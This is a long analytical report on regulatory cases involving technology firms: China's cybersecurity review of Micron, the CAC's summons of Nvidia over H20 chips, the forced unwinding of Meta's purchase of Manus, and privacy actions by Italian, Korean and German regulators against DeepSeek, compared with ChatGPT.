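Most foreign observers saw the ban as retaliation. In October 2022 the United States had cut China off from advanced chips and the equipment to make them. In December it blacklisted Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a state-backed Chinese rival of Micron that had been negotiating to supply Apple. Japan announced its own limits on chipmaking equipment in the same week that the CAC opened the review. The ruling came on the last day of a G7 summit in Hiroshima where leaders condemned "economic coercion" by China. RANE (2023), a risk-analysis firm, thought the date was deliberate.

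Some of the evidence that the Micron review was retaliatory comes from Chinese officials, who said privately that the case reflected the growing influence of "pro-retaliation" voices in Beijing, according to AJOT. Chinese media had also singled out Micron before the ruling. DigiChina cites an article in the Chinese technology press accusing the company of lobbying for American restrictions and profiting from them. DigiChina didn't check the accusation, but its wide circulation matters more here than its truth, because a company's lobbying record has no bearing on whether its chips are safe.

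Restricting Micron also did little harm to Chinese buyers, who could replace its industry-standard chips with ones from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. WilmerHale expected China to spare American chipmakers that were harder to replace. China did not open formal cybersecurity reviews of those chipmakers in the next two years, but it did put other regulatory pressure on some of them through SAMR's cases against Nvidia and Qualcomm.

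Nationality set Micron apart from Samsung and SK Hynix, the Korean companies that sell nearly the same products and that the CAC did not review. If the CAC had worried about a weakness common to memory chips, it should have examined all three suppliers. If it had simply wanted to protect Chinese manufacturers, it would have had little reason to spare the Korean companies, which were best placed to take Micron's sales.

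Even if that last point is right, a Chinese official could defend the ban, because reviewers must also weigh political threats to supply. Hong Yanqing, a Chinese law professor and data-governance expert quoted by DigiChina, pointed to this criterion and to the shock that changing American export rules had given chip supply chains. A power grid operator has good reason to avoid a supplier whose government may block its sales. This is a better argument than the CAC's, which was about cybersecurity risks in the products. But it is incomplete, because Samsung and SK Hynix depend on American equipment and technology, which gives Washington some leverage over their sales too, though less than over Micron's.

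The other defence is that the United States had done the same to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, and more harshly. Congress barred federal agencies from buying Huawei equipment in 2018, and the Commerce Department restricted sales of American technology to the company a year later. The US government never published technical proof that Huawei had spied through its equipment, and Huawei denied doing so. The Micron ban was mild by comparison, since it covered one group of buyers and did not restrict Micron's suppliers.

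The procedures differed more. Huawei challenged the federal purchasing ban in an American court, which rejected its case in 2020 in a reasoned public judgment, whereas Micron had only a right to complain about biased reviewers. Britain disclosed more of its evidence. A government-supervised centre examined Huawei's code for years and published annual reports that described serious engineering defects, which British officials did not attribute to interference by the Chinese state. The CAC should have given Micron's customers roughly this kind of finding.

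The comparison with Huawei is also hard to reconcile with China's official account. If the ban is justified because the United States acted first against Huawei, then it is a response to American policy, as critics say. China may well have been entitled to respond, but the CAC called the ban a "necessary measure" for national security and said that foreign products remained welcome if they complied with Chinese law. That explanation excludes reciprocity as a reason for the ban.

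The CAC's treatment of Chinese companies only slightly supports its case. Before Micron, it had reviewed Didi, two truck-hailing services, a recruitment app and an academic database, all Chinese, and Didi's fine was far larger than anything it imposed on Micron. The CAC therefore doesn't use its powers only against foreign companies, but these earlier cases concerned how platforms handled data, so they don't show how it would treat a Chinese chipmaker accused of the same defects as Micron.

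### What the ban cost Micron

Mainland China provided nearly 11% of Micron's revenue in the year before the ban. Chinascope, which summarises Chinese media, gives the shares for the next three years. *Micron Has $14.6 Billion in China-Linked Revenue* (Duprey, 2026) reports the fiscal 2026 figures from the company's annual filing.

| Micron's fiscal year | Mainland China's share of revenue | Source |
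|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10.8% | RANE |
| 2023 | 14.0% | Chinascope |
| 2024 | 12.1% | Chinascope |
| 2025 | 7.1% | Chinascope |
| 2026 | 6.3% | calculated from Duprey |

Duprey's headline figure of about 11% for 2026 includes customers based in Hong Kong, so it can't be compared with the 10.8% of 2022. The rise in 2023 is also misleading, because Micron's total revenue roughly halved that year in a slump in memory prices, and the ban came only in the last months of the year.

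Micron's mainland China revenue rose from about $2.7 billion in fiscal 2025 to $8.3 billion in fiscal 2026, because the AI boom raised demand and prices for memory everywhere. Three years after the CAC's ban, Micron's sales to mainland China were far higher than before it. China's share of Micron's revenue had fallen only because sales elsewhere had grown even faster.

In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron would stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because the business had never recovered from the ban (*Micron to exit server chips business in China after ban, sources say*, carried by Air Freight News). Micron would still supply two Chinese customers with large data centres abroad, one of them the computer maker Lenovo, and would go on selling chips for cars and phones in China. It had missed a boom in Chinese computing data centres, where investment rose ninefold in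 2024 to 24.7 billion yuan ($3.4 billion), according to procurement documents that Reuters examined. Many data centres are not obviously critical infrastructure, which suggests that the ban's effects reached beyond its legal scope. In 2023 RANE had expected Chinese technology companies that wanted political support to drop Micron whether or not the ban covered them.

Washington reportedly pressed South Korea to keep its chipmakers from replacing Micron, but a Korean vice minister left the decision to the companies the day after the ruling. Samsung and SK Hynix gained, as did the Chinese memory makers YMTC and CXMT. *Micron posts record revenue on AI surge* (Liu, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the two Chinese companies were winning market share in ordinary memory, though foreign suppliers still dominated the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The ban began as an answer to Washington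 but also served Chinese industrial policy, whether or not Beijing intended that.

### Nvidia's H20: a summons instead of a review

On 31 July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 and submit supporting documents. It said that American lawmakers had called for advanced chips to carry tracking functions, and that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

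A summons is not a cybersecurity review, so it triggers none of a review's deadlines and requires no conclusion. Linklaters notes that the CAC often holds such interviews before it imposes a formal penalty, which gives a company the chance to correct a problem. In October 2025, more than two months after the summons, Reuters reported that the authorities had taken no regulatory action against Nvidia over security. A Chinese industry group had made similar accusations against Intel, which also led to no action.

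The CAC's question had some basis. In May 2025 Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require export-controlled AI chips to include a way to verify their location. Members of both parties introduced a version in the House. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supported the effort, had also proposed preventing chips from starting up without a proper licence. Eight days before the summons, the White House recommended in its AI Action Plan that the government explore location verification.

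Location checks of this kind are technically feasible. A server at a known site sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored on it. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. This gives a rough position, enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but only if the chip is connected and its software runs the check. Remote shutdown would need something more intrusive, such as a chip that stops working unless it regularly receives a valid licence.

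But a proposal to build such functions into future chips is not evidence that the H20 had them. The bills had not passed, and their sponsors wanted a law because they did not think existing chips had these functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor that would let others access or control them. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, responded to Washington as much as Beijing with a broader rejection of tracking features and "kill switches", arguing that hackers would exploit them.

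Nvidia could not have fully satisfied the CAC with documents, because paperwork can't prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors has no hidden function. An independent laboratory could have tested the H20 and its software, and a clean result would have been evidence, though not proof, that the chip had no hidden function. If the CAC commissioned such a test, it didn't publish the result.

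The timing of the Nvidia case fits retaliation less well than that of the Micron case. The CAC opened the Micron review while Washington was tightening its controls, but it summoned Nvidia about two weeks after the company announced that Washington would let it resume H20 sales. A government that wanted to punish export controls would be unlikely to act just after one was relaxed. Beijing may have wanted to steer buyers towards Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, or to show that it would not be grateful for a weakened chip. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had encouraged the second response in July by saying that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

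In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025, before the American licence requirement took full effect, to about $50 million in the quarter to October, when the company was again free to seek Chinese buyers. Nvidia attributed the missing orders to geopolitics and growing competition in China. It lost more of its market than Micron did, although only Micron received a ruling. The effect of the summons cannot be separated from that of the private instructions to buyers, and the CAC may have intended the summons as a public reason for those instructions.

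### American AI models as the next target

The CAC used the Micron procedure against another American company on 6 August 2026, when it opened a review of products sold in China by Palo Alto Networks, which makes network-security software and equipment. Xinhua's *China's cybersecurity regulator conducts review of Palo Alto Networks products* (2026) gives nearly the same three aims as the Micron notice and no technical reason for the review. The choice of product is easier to defend this time because security software inspects a network's traffic and often has deep access to its machines, so a flaw or hidden function in it would matter far more than one in a memory chip.

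In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in the CAC's journal that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber were signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find software flaws and write malicious code. He said such capabilities posed serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

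The warning is hard to dismiss as a pretext. The intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had said in June that advanced AI could transform cyberattacks within months. But Chen also complained in the article about foreign technology controls and monopolies, and his ministry is one of the thirteen bodies that can propose a cybersecurity review. In 2023, President Xi reportedly put him in charge of investigations into foreign companies' operations in China. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen called for stronger security reviews and warned that Chinese users were leaking sensitive data by entering it into foreign AI products.

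Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI officially offers its models in mainland China, but the text of the rules would not prevent a review. The rules cover application software and cloud computing services, which could plausibly include a model that customers reach over the internet. Article 16 lets the authorities examine any network product or service they believe affects national security, even if no one in China has bought it. In practice, the CAC has reviewed foreign products "sold in China", and the underlying law concerns purchases by critical operators. Reviewing a product with no official Chinese customers would go beyond the system's usual scope, though the CAC's review of Didi did so too.

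Such a review would also do little harm to unregistered foreign models, which already have no legal public market in China because AI services offered to the public must pass a security review and register before launch. The CAC could forbid critical operators to use these models, which would affect employees who reach them through intermediaries or personal accounts. But the fine is one to ten times the purchase price, so it would be zero when an employee uses a free account.

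China could also retaliate under its amended Cybersecurity Law, which since January 2026 has covered any foreign organisation whose activities endanger the country's network security. In severe cases, the Ministry of Public Security can freeze the organisation's assets, though a developer with no assets in China would have little to freeze. The law can apply to a company that sells nothing in China, but only if its activities are harmful, and it is doubtful that building a model others could misuse would qualify.

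The CAC could put more pressure on American companies that do sell in China and build these models into their products. If an office program or a security tool sends text to an American model, the CAC can review the product under its ordinary rules and require critical operators to remove it. The seller would then have to choose between the model and its Chinese customers, and the model's developer would not be a party to the review.

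## Meta and Manus: China's reversal of a completed AI takeover

SAMR and the CAC had leverage over foreign companies because those companies sold products in China. In April 2026 the Chinese government used investment review against a deal with a weaker connection to the country. The American company Meta had bought Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports, from a company registered in Singapore. Four months after the purchase, the review office at the NDRC, China's planning agency, ordered the companies to undo it. According to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), this was the first time China had reversed a completed deal under its 2021 review rules.

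### From Beijing to Singapore

Manus began in China. Its founder, Xiao Hong, set up Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in April 2022, and engineers there developed the early version. Chambers' legal analysis, *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, reports that Xiao still held 28% of that company in early 2025. By then a Singapore company with nearly the same name had existed for about two years. When Manus launched in March 2025, Chinese state media celebrated it as the country's next DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer. But Manus had no language model of its own. It ran on Western models, as Crellin (2026) points out in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, so its engineers' main contribution was the software that directed those models.

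That spring Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment in the company. The United States had begun restricting American investment in Chinese AI in January, and critics objected to Benchmark funding a Chinese competitor. Manus soon laid off staff in China, moved its headquarters and senior researchers to Singapore and blocked Chinese visitors from its website, according to the law firm Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026). Investors call this kind of move "Singapore washing". It addressed the American restrictions and criticism, but Crellin notes that it also got Manus around Chinese limits on sending intellectual property and capital abroad.

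On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Neither company disclosed the price, which the press reported as between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Meta promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China.

### A trade inquiry becomes an investment review

The commerce ministry opened the inquiry, and on 7 January 2026 the Financial Times reported that its officials were asking whether Manus had needed an export licence to move its staff and technology to Singapore and then sell itself to Meta (relayed in Zhang and Xing (2026), *China Reviews Meta’s $2bn Acquisition of AI Platform Manus*). A ministry spokesman, He Yadong, confirmed the next day that the ministry and other departments would assess the deal. In the translation given by Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*, he named the rules on export controls, technology trade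 and outbound investment, but not the security review of foreign investment, which eventually ended the deal.

Export law was poorly suited to reversing the takeover. *The Manus Decision* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that China's catalogue of controlled technologies has no entry for AI agents or large language models. The nearest entry, from 2020, covers personalised recommendation. Withers thinks Manus's technology probably fell under it, though Chambers finds no public evidence that officials ever applied it. Export controls also gave the government no power to reverse a sale. According to O'Melveny, merger control would have required evidence of harm to competition and a published, reasoned decision, neither of which the NDRC's office needed.

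By March the NDRC had summoned the founders, Xiao and chief scientist Ji Yichao, to Beijing and asked them about possible breaches of the foreign investment rules. It then told them they could not leave the country, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). They could still travel within China, but both men lived in Singapore. The Wall Street Journal described the instruction as guidance rather than a formal ban. Even so, it must have been hard to refuse, because the NDRC was deciding the fate of their company. The commerce ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter.

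### How China claimed authority over a Singapore company

The one-sentence order of 27 April prohibited the foreign acquisition of the Manus "project" and required the parties to withdraw from the deal. It did not mention Meta or give a reason. Meta replied that the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected "an appropriate resolution to the inquiry".

The review rules cover investment that foreigners make "directly or indirectly" within China, according to the English text in UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator*. Chambers offers a plausible explanation of how the office applied these rules to a Singapore company. In its account, officials treated Manus as a single undertaking that engineers had started in Beijing and later moved abroad, so Meta had indirectly taken control of something Chinese by buying the Singapore company. The word "project" fits this theory,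 since a project can stay the same while the companies that own it change.

It is unclear whether the deal was an investment "within China". If Manus still had a Chinese subsidiary, buying its parent was clearly an indirect investment in China. But Morgan Lewis says Manus had dissolved its original Chinese company. In that case, China's claim rests on where the technology came from, which extends a rule about investment in China to sales of things once developed there. Meta's announcement included a promise to wind down Manus's remaining business in China, which slightly supports the Chinese side because it implies that some was left. The office has never explained which of these facts it relied on, and because its decisions are final, no court will require it to.

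The companies had also not reported the deal in advance. Withers says that most investors and their advisers saw little point in reporting because the rules set no specific penalty for failing to do so. Under Article 16, the office is supposed to order the parties to an unreported deal to file, and may force a sale if they refuse. The office has not said whether it ordered a filing here. Chambers, writing from the standpoint of a Chinese disputes lawyer, argues that such a bare order probably followed failed negotiations over conditions and did not come as a surprise to the companies. That may be right, but the order itself provides no evidence of such negotiations.

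### What it took to undo the deal

Meta had to do more than give up its shares, because it had already started to integrate Manus. From the beginning of June, it barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems and barred Meta employees from using Manus for internal projects. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) also describes a memo telling employees to move existing work to Meta's own tools.

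Reversing the deal also required a buyer, and in June the founders were trying to raise $1 billion. A week or so later, The Information reported that early investors would pay $2 billion, including the Chinese internet company Tencent and the venture firms ZhenFund and HSG, formerly the Chinese arm of Sequoia Capital (The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026)). On 12 August Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported that Tencent and other original shareholders were buying Manus back. The reversal restored Chinese ownership, although Meta had promised to remove every Chinese owner.

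The reversal also disrupted service for some users. Manus told users on 11 August that it would delete data that some of them had created since 29 December, the day of the takeover. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) reports that affected users had to back up their files by 23 August, lost access for about two days and could restore the files from 25 August. Manus attributed the deletion to regulatory requirements in certain places, which it did not identify. In early September, TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that the company was running independently under its original founders.

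Returning the shares would not erase whatever Meta's engineers learned in the five months they had to study how Manus worked. The reversal may also bring Manus closer to Beijing's control than it was before the sale. The Business Times reports that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China.

Meta did not fight the order, although the NDRC has no power over shares in a Singapore company. Morgan Lewis argues that such orders are more effective the more the parties still have at stake in China. Meta's apps are blocked there, but Chinese companies advertising to people abroad supplied about $18 billion of its revenue in 2024, roughly nine times the price of Manus. The founders' freedom to leave China was also at stake, since the authorities had reportedly kept them in the country.

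### Leverage before a summit

The order came less than a month before President Trump was due to visit Beijing in May. Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) quotes the analyst Lian Jye Su as saying that the ban "mirrors U.S. export controls, entity lists, and investment curbs on China". Even Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, called the decision "unusual in both its timing and its force" and connected it with intensifying international competition in AI. The order also came with no stated reasons and no appeal, which are two of the signs of a retaliatory review.

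Neither the start nor the end of the case fits this reading well. The commerce ministry confirmed its inquiry ten days after Manus announced the sale, so the sale is enough to explain the inquiry without any American provocation. If officials wanted something to trade at the summit, they would have been wise to keep the case open, as SAMR did with Nvidia. A government can't offer to drop an order that the companies have already carried out, and Meta was still carrying this one out in June and August. The summit may have affected the timing or persuaded officials to show firmness beforehand, but it doesn't explain why they wanted the deal reversed.

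### Keeping technology and engineers in China

The commerce ministry first asked about technology and staff leaving the country, and the authorities later concentrated on the two people who knew the technology best. In *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026), Kenneth Zhou, a Beijing lawyer, lists the likely concerns: the transfer of strategic technology, data connected to China, an apparent attempt to escape Chinese rules by moving offshore, and the gain to an American rival. Morgan Lewis adds that if Manus had succeeded, other founders could have copied its approach.

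Some facts count against this explanation. Manus depended on Western models, and the government had not put AI agents on its own list of controlled technologies, which is odd if it considered them vital. The remedy also returned neither the jobs nor the research to China, though it did deny the company to an American competitor and warn others. Of the three explanations, this one still accounts for the most, including the reported travel restriction, which neither a summit nor a routine investment review would require. It describes industrial policy, or an attempt to contain the United States as Washington tries to contain China. Retaliation is a different motive, though officials who feel that the United States is holding their country back may not separate the two carefully.

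### The comparison with American investment review

China's defenders can argue that the United States does the same. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can also review unreported deals and press for their reversal after closing. In 2019 it pushed the Chinese company Kunlun to sell the dating app Grindr, which Kunlun already owned, without publishing its reasons. TikTok is the closer parallel. Its Chinese owner, ByteDance, bought the video app Musical.ly in 2017, and in August 2020 the US government ordered ByteDance to give up the American business that grew out of that purchase.

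This comparison justifies the power better than it justifies China's use of it. Musical.ly had offices in Shanghai, but it also had an American business and millions of American users when ByteDance bought it. Washington was acting on a business that existed in the United States, whereas most of the links to China that Beijing could cite in Manus were in the past. The TikTok dispute also led to a 2024 statute, a published committee report and a reasoned Supreme Court judgment upholding the law in January 2025. As Chambers notes, the Americans let the business reorganise where it was, with ByteDance keeping a stake of just under 20%, while China required the parties to restore the situation before the deal. None of the American cases involved barring a company's founders from returning home.

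The Manus order looks ordinary in its legal form, since the rules had been in force for five years and covered this kind of technology. But China claimed unusually broad authority, and its motive was probably industrial.

### What changed for founders and investors

China's new outbound investment regulations, which took effect on 1 July 2026, closed part of the gap that the case had exposed. They forbid investors to transfer restricted technology by sending staff to work abroad or arranging training there, which is close to what officials suspected Manus of doing. Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations* translates the main articles. Article 13, on technology transfer, still applies only to technology the government has listed. Article 15 has no such limit. It provides for security reviews of outbound investments and of the sale of related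 assets, so officials would no longer need to describe the sale of a Singapore company as foreign investment in China.

Managers responsible for a prohibited investment can be fined at most 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The power to order a sale and confiscate the gains would matter far more to a founder expecting a share of $2 billion.

Withers cites news reports that Beijing now also requires large technology companies, including ByteDance and the AI developer Moonshot, to get government approval before accepting American capital. It reports that only one Chinese company with an offshore holding structure won clearance to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2026, down from about 20 in a comparable period of 2025. That quarter ended before the Manus order, so the order can't have caused the drop, but both look like parts of one policy.

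American rules make the position worse for companies caught between the two governments. Before April, an American fund could argue that a startup that had cut its Chinese ties was no longer Chinese under US investment restrictions. Morgan Lewis points out that China has undermined this argument by showing that it can still control such a company. US officials may treat the startup as Chinese because Beijing does. Relocation clauses, which investors wrote into contracts to satisfy Washington, can attract the attention of Chinese reviewers. *The Double-edged Sword of China's Export Control Application in Southeast Asia* (Gong, 2026) concludes that Southeast Asia is no longer a low-risk "buffer zone" for Chinese technology firms.

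Beijing has tried to limit the alarm. Yuyuan Tantian insisted that the decision was not a ban on AI companies going abroad, and Geopolitechs had already read the ministry's careful wording in January as an attempt to avoid frightening away companies and talent. But the decision may still encourage founders to leave China earlier. Manus got into difficulty because its engineers built the product in Beijing before they left, so an engineer who hopes to sell to an American company now has a reason to leave before writing any code.

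## DeepSeek and ChatGPT: data-protection actions in Europe and South Korea

Chinese authorities brought all the cases described so far. In early 2025, privacy regulators in Italy, South Korea and Germany acted against a Chinese company, DeepSeek, after millions of people had downloaded its chatbot within days. Around the same time, several American government bodies banned the app from official devices on security grounds. The Italian case is the most useful for detecting bias, because the same regulator had blocked OpenAI's ChatGPT two years earlier for similar reasons.

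### What a privacy regulator can demand

A chatbot company trains its model on text that mentions real people, much of it copied from websites, and stores what users type. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), it needs a legal basis for each of these uses of personal data, such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's own interests. It must also tell people what it collects, why, and which countries it sends the data to. The GDPR doesn't explicitly require chatbots to check users' ages, but Italy's regulator, the Garante, has derived that duty from the general rules on designing services safely.

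On 28 January 2025 the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (2025) asked DeepSeek what information it used to train its system and, if it had scraped personal data from the web, how it had informed users. It gave the company 20 days to answer.

Under EU law, a company can send personal data freely to a country if the European Commission has issued an adequacy decision, which states that the country protects it well enough. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2025) listed fifteen countries and territories with such decisions, including the United States and South Korea but not China. To send data to any other country, a company usually signs standard contracts with the recipient and must show that local law and practice don't stop the recipient from following them. The data must have protection "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU.

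South Korean law relies more on consent and disclosure than EU law does, which largely explains why DeepSeek could settle its case in Seoul within months but not the one in Berlin.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

DeepSeek replied to the Garante after one day. It said that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and was not subject to the GDPR. The Garante rejected this on 30 January and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately. *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2025) contains the reasoning.

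The Garante found that registered users in Italy could still use DeepSeek's website, and it considered this enough to bring the company under the GDPR. The conclusion is reasonable because DeepSeek's app had been in the Italian app stores until that week. Access to the website is a somewhat weak basis for it, since the GDPR's preamble states that a website's mere accessibility does not prove an intention to serve a country.

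The Garante then listed the breaches. DeepSeek had not answered the regulator's main questions. Its privacy policy was incomplete, existed only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of data, which made it hard for users to exercise their rights. The company had no representative in the EU. The Garante also treated the storage of users' data in China as a breach of the GDPR's article on security, but did not explain why the storage was insecure.

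The Garante did not cite the rules on sending data abroad, and may have chosen the article on security to avoid a difficulty in applying them. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, someone who types personal data into a foreign website is not legally "transferring" it. The transfer rules apply if the foreign company then passes the data to another firm, such as a hosting contractor.

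The Garante called its order "definitive" but also described it as an urgent step pending a full investigation. It appears not to have published any later decision on DeepSeek, so the order still stood in 2026. Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, has had more success. It opened a case in June 2025 because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its answers might be false. DeepSeek, which had earlier denied being in the Italian market, negotiated with the authority and promised better warnings, and the case was closed around the turn of the year.

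### South Korea: a suspension with terms

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) announced its investigation on 7 February 2025, and new downloads stopped mid-month. The PIPC had recommended a pause, and DeepSeek accepted, admitting that it had not paid enough attention to Korean privacy law. Press reports variously describe this as a suspension by the regulator or a withdrawal by DeepSeek. Existing users could keep using the app.

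On 24 April the PIPC announced that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States without informing users or getting their consent. It had also sent the text of users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner ByteDance. DeepSeek said it had done this to improve the user experience and had stopped sending prompts on 10 April.

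The PIPC told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had passed on, appoint a representative in South Korea and improve its security. According to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), these recommendations would have the force of an official order if DeepSeek accepted them within 10 days, and it would then have to report on its progress within 60 days. The app returned to Korean stores on 28 April with a revised privacy policy that let users refuse some transfers abroad. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* records that the case concluded on 27 November 2025.

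Nam Seok, the PIPC official who led the investigation, said that ChatGPT also sent data abroad, but that DeepSeek had failed to tell users or ask their permission (Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025)).

The PIPC's other cases mostly support him. In July 2024 it fined the Chinese shopping site AliExpress 1.97 billion won (about $1.4 million) for passing shoppers' details to foreign sellers without disclosure. Shortly before the DeepSeek case it also penalised the Korean company Kakao Pay for sending all its users' data to the Chinese payment company Alipay without their consent, according to the PIPC. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* adds that the regulator used this breach to justify ordering the deletion of a model built with the data. Both cases involved Chinese companies, so on their own they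 don't rule out a special suspicion of China. But the PIPC's largest penalties at the time of the DeepSeek case were against the American companies Google and Meta, which it fined a combined 100 billion won (about $70 million) in 2022 for tracking users without proper consent.

Politics played some part. Several South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek on their own computers in early February, as the PIPC began its investigation. But the government let the app back after ten weeks, which would have been odd if it had wanted to keep DeepSeek out of the country.

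### Berlin's request to Apple and Google

On 6 May 2025 the Berlin privacy commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to remove its app from the German app stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for those transfers. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under an article of the EU's Digital Services Act that lets anyone notify a platform of such content.

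The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) based her case on Article 46 of the GDPR, which covers data transfers abroad. She argued that DeepSeek passed users' data to Chinese processors, that Chinese authorities had extensive access to data held by Chinese companies, and that users had no enforceable rights or effective remedies in China. It was clearer than in Italy that the GDPR applied, because DeepSeek offered its app in German, with a German description.

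Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek had ignored the May request, while Kamp said the company had been unable to provide convincing evidence that it protected German users' data. DeepSeek never publicly argued that Chinese law met the European standard.

Kamp could have fined DeepSeek but chose not to because she could not have collected the money in China, according to The Edge Singapore (2025). DeepSeek had no office and no known assets in the EU. Apple and Google had both, so she turned to them, but her notice was not binding. Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back* reports that the app was still available in August, that Google had said it did not intend to remove it and that Apple had not answered. Kamp's annual report for 2025 still described the block as "requested", so headlines about a German ban were wrong.

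Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* criticised the method for making app stores judge complicated privacy disputes. The objection is serious because Apple and Google would have had to decide from the notice and Berlin's two-page press release whether Chinese surveillance law met a European legal test. If they had removed the app, DeepSeek would have lost its German users without a regulator issuing an order that it could challenge in court. The method would be convenient for a government that wanted to use privacy law for retaliation, but in this case the commissioner gave her reasons and the companies were free to refuse.

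### The same regulator and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault at OpenAI exposed some ChatGPT users' data. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini called the block excessive, which suggests that the regulator was not acting on the government's behalf. OpenAI offered to cooperate, and on 11 April the Garante suspended the block in return for a list of measures, including a public information campaign.

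The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced that December. It accused the company of failing to report the data breach, training its models without first identifying a legal basis, not informing people adequately, lacking age checks and never running the campaign. It also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. OpenAI said the fine was nearly twenty times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period.

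| | ChatGPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach | 30 January 2025, two days after the first questions |
| Grounds in both cases | No clear legal basis, poor information for users | No clear legal basis, poor information for users |
| Other grounds | Age checks, unreported breach, missing campaign | Storage in China, no EU representative, failure to cooperate |
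| Company's reply | Offered to cooperate | Denied that EU law applied |
| Position in 2026 | Available in Italy, fine annulled | Order still in force, no fine |

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's fine against OpenAI. The judge ruled that the Garante was the wrong authority to punish the company, and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken privacy law.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in the EU deals mainly with the regulator of that country. OpenAI had created an Irish subsidiary, and the Irish regulator formally recognised it as the company's EU base on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened its penalty case. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before 15 February, and it sent Ireland only the files on continuing ones. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction. Relying on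 a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, she ruled that an unfinished case must move to the new lead regulator. The Garante's case was unfinished in February because it did not adopt its final decision until November.

DeepSeek cannot use this defence because it has no EU base, which means any national regulator may act against it. OpenAI was in the same position until February 2024, so the difference comes from how the companies organised themselves. But the ruling shows that a company's readiness to open a European office can matter more than what it did with people's data.

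Most of the differences between the two Italian cases have an ordinary explanation. The Garante told OpenAI within two weeks how it could resume service and never did the same for DeepSeek, but OpenAI had offered to cooperate, while DeepSeek had denied the regulator's authority. The Garante has also been strict with smaller American companies. In February 2023 it blocked the companion chatbot Replika, and in 2025 it fined Replika's developer, Luka, €5 million.

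The objection to storage in China is harder to explain this way. When the Garante blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, the United States had no adequacy decision either, because the EU's highest court had struck down the previous one in 2020. OpenAI kept Italian users' data in the United States, and the Garante did not object to that. The Garante may have worried more about China, although in 2022 it had ordered an Italian website operator to stop sending visitors' data to the United States through Google Analytics. DeepSeek's other breaches would still have supported the order without the point about China.

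### TikTok and data that stayed outside China

The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) is TikTok's lead data-protection regulator in the EU because the company has its EU base in Dublin. In May 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million, of which €485 million was for unlawful data transfers to China and €45 million was for not telling users about them. TikTok stored European data mostly in the United States and Singapore, but staff in China could access it remotely, and the DPC counted that as a transfer.

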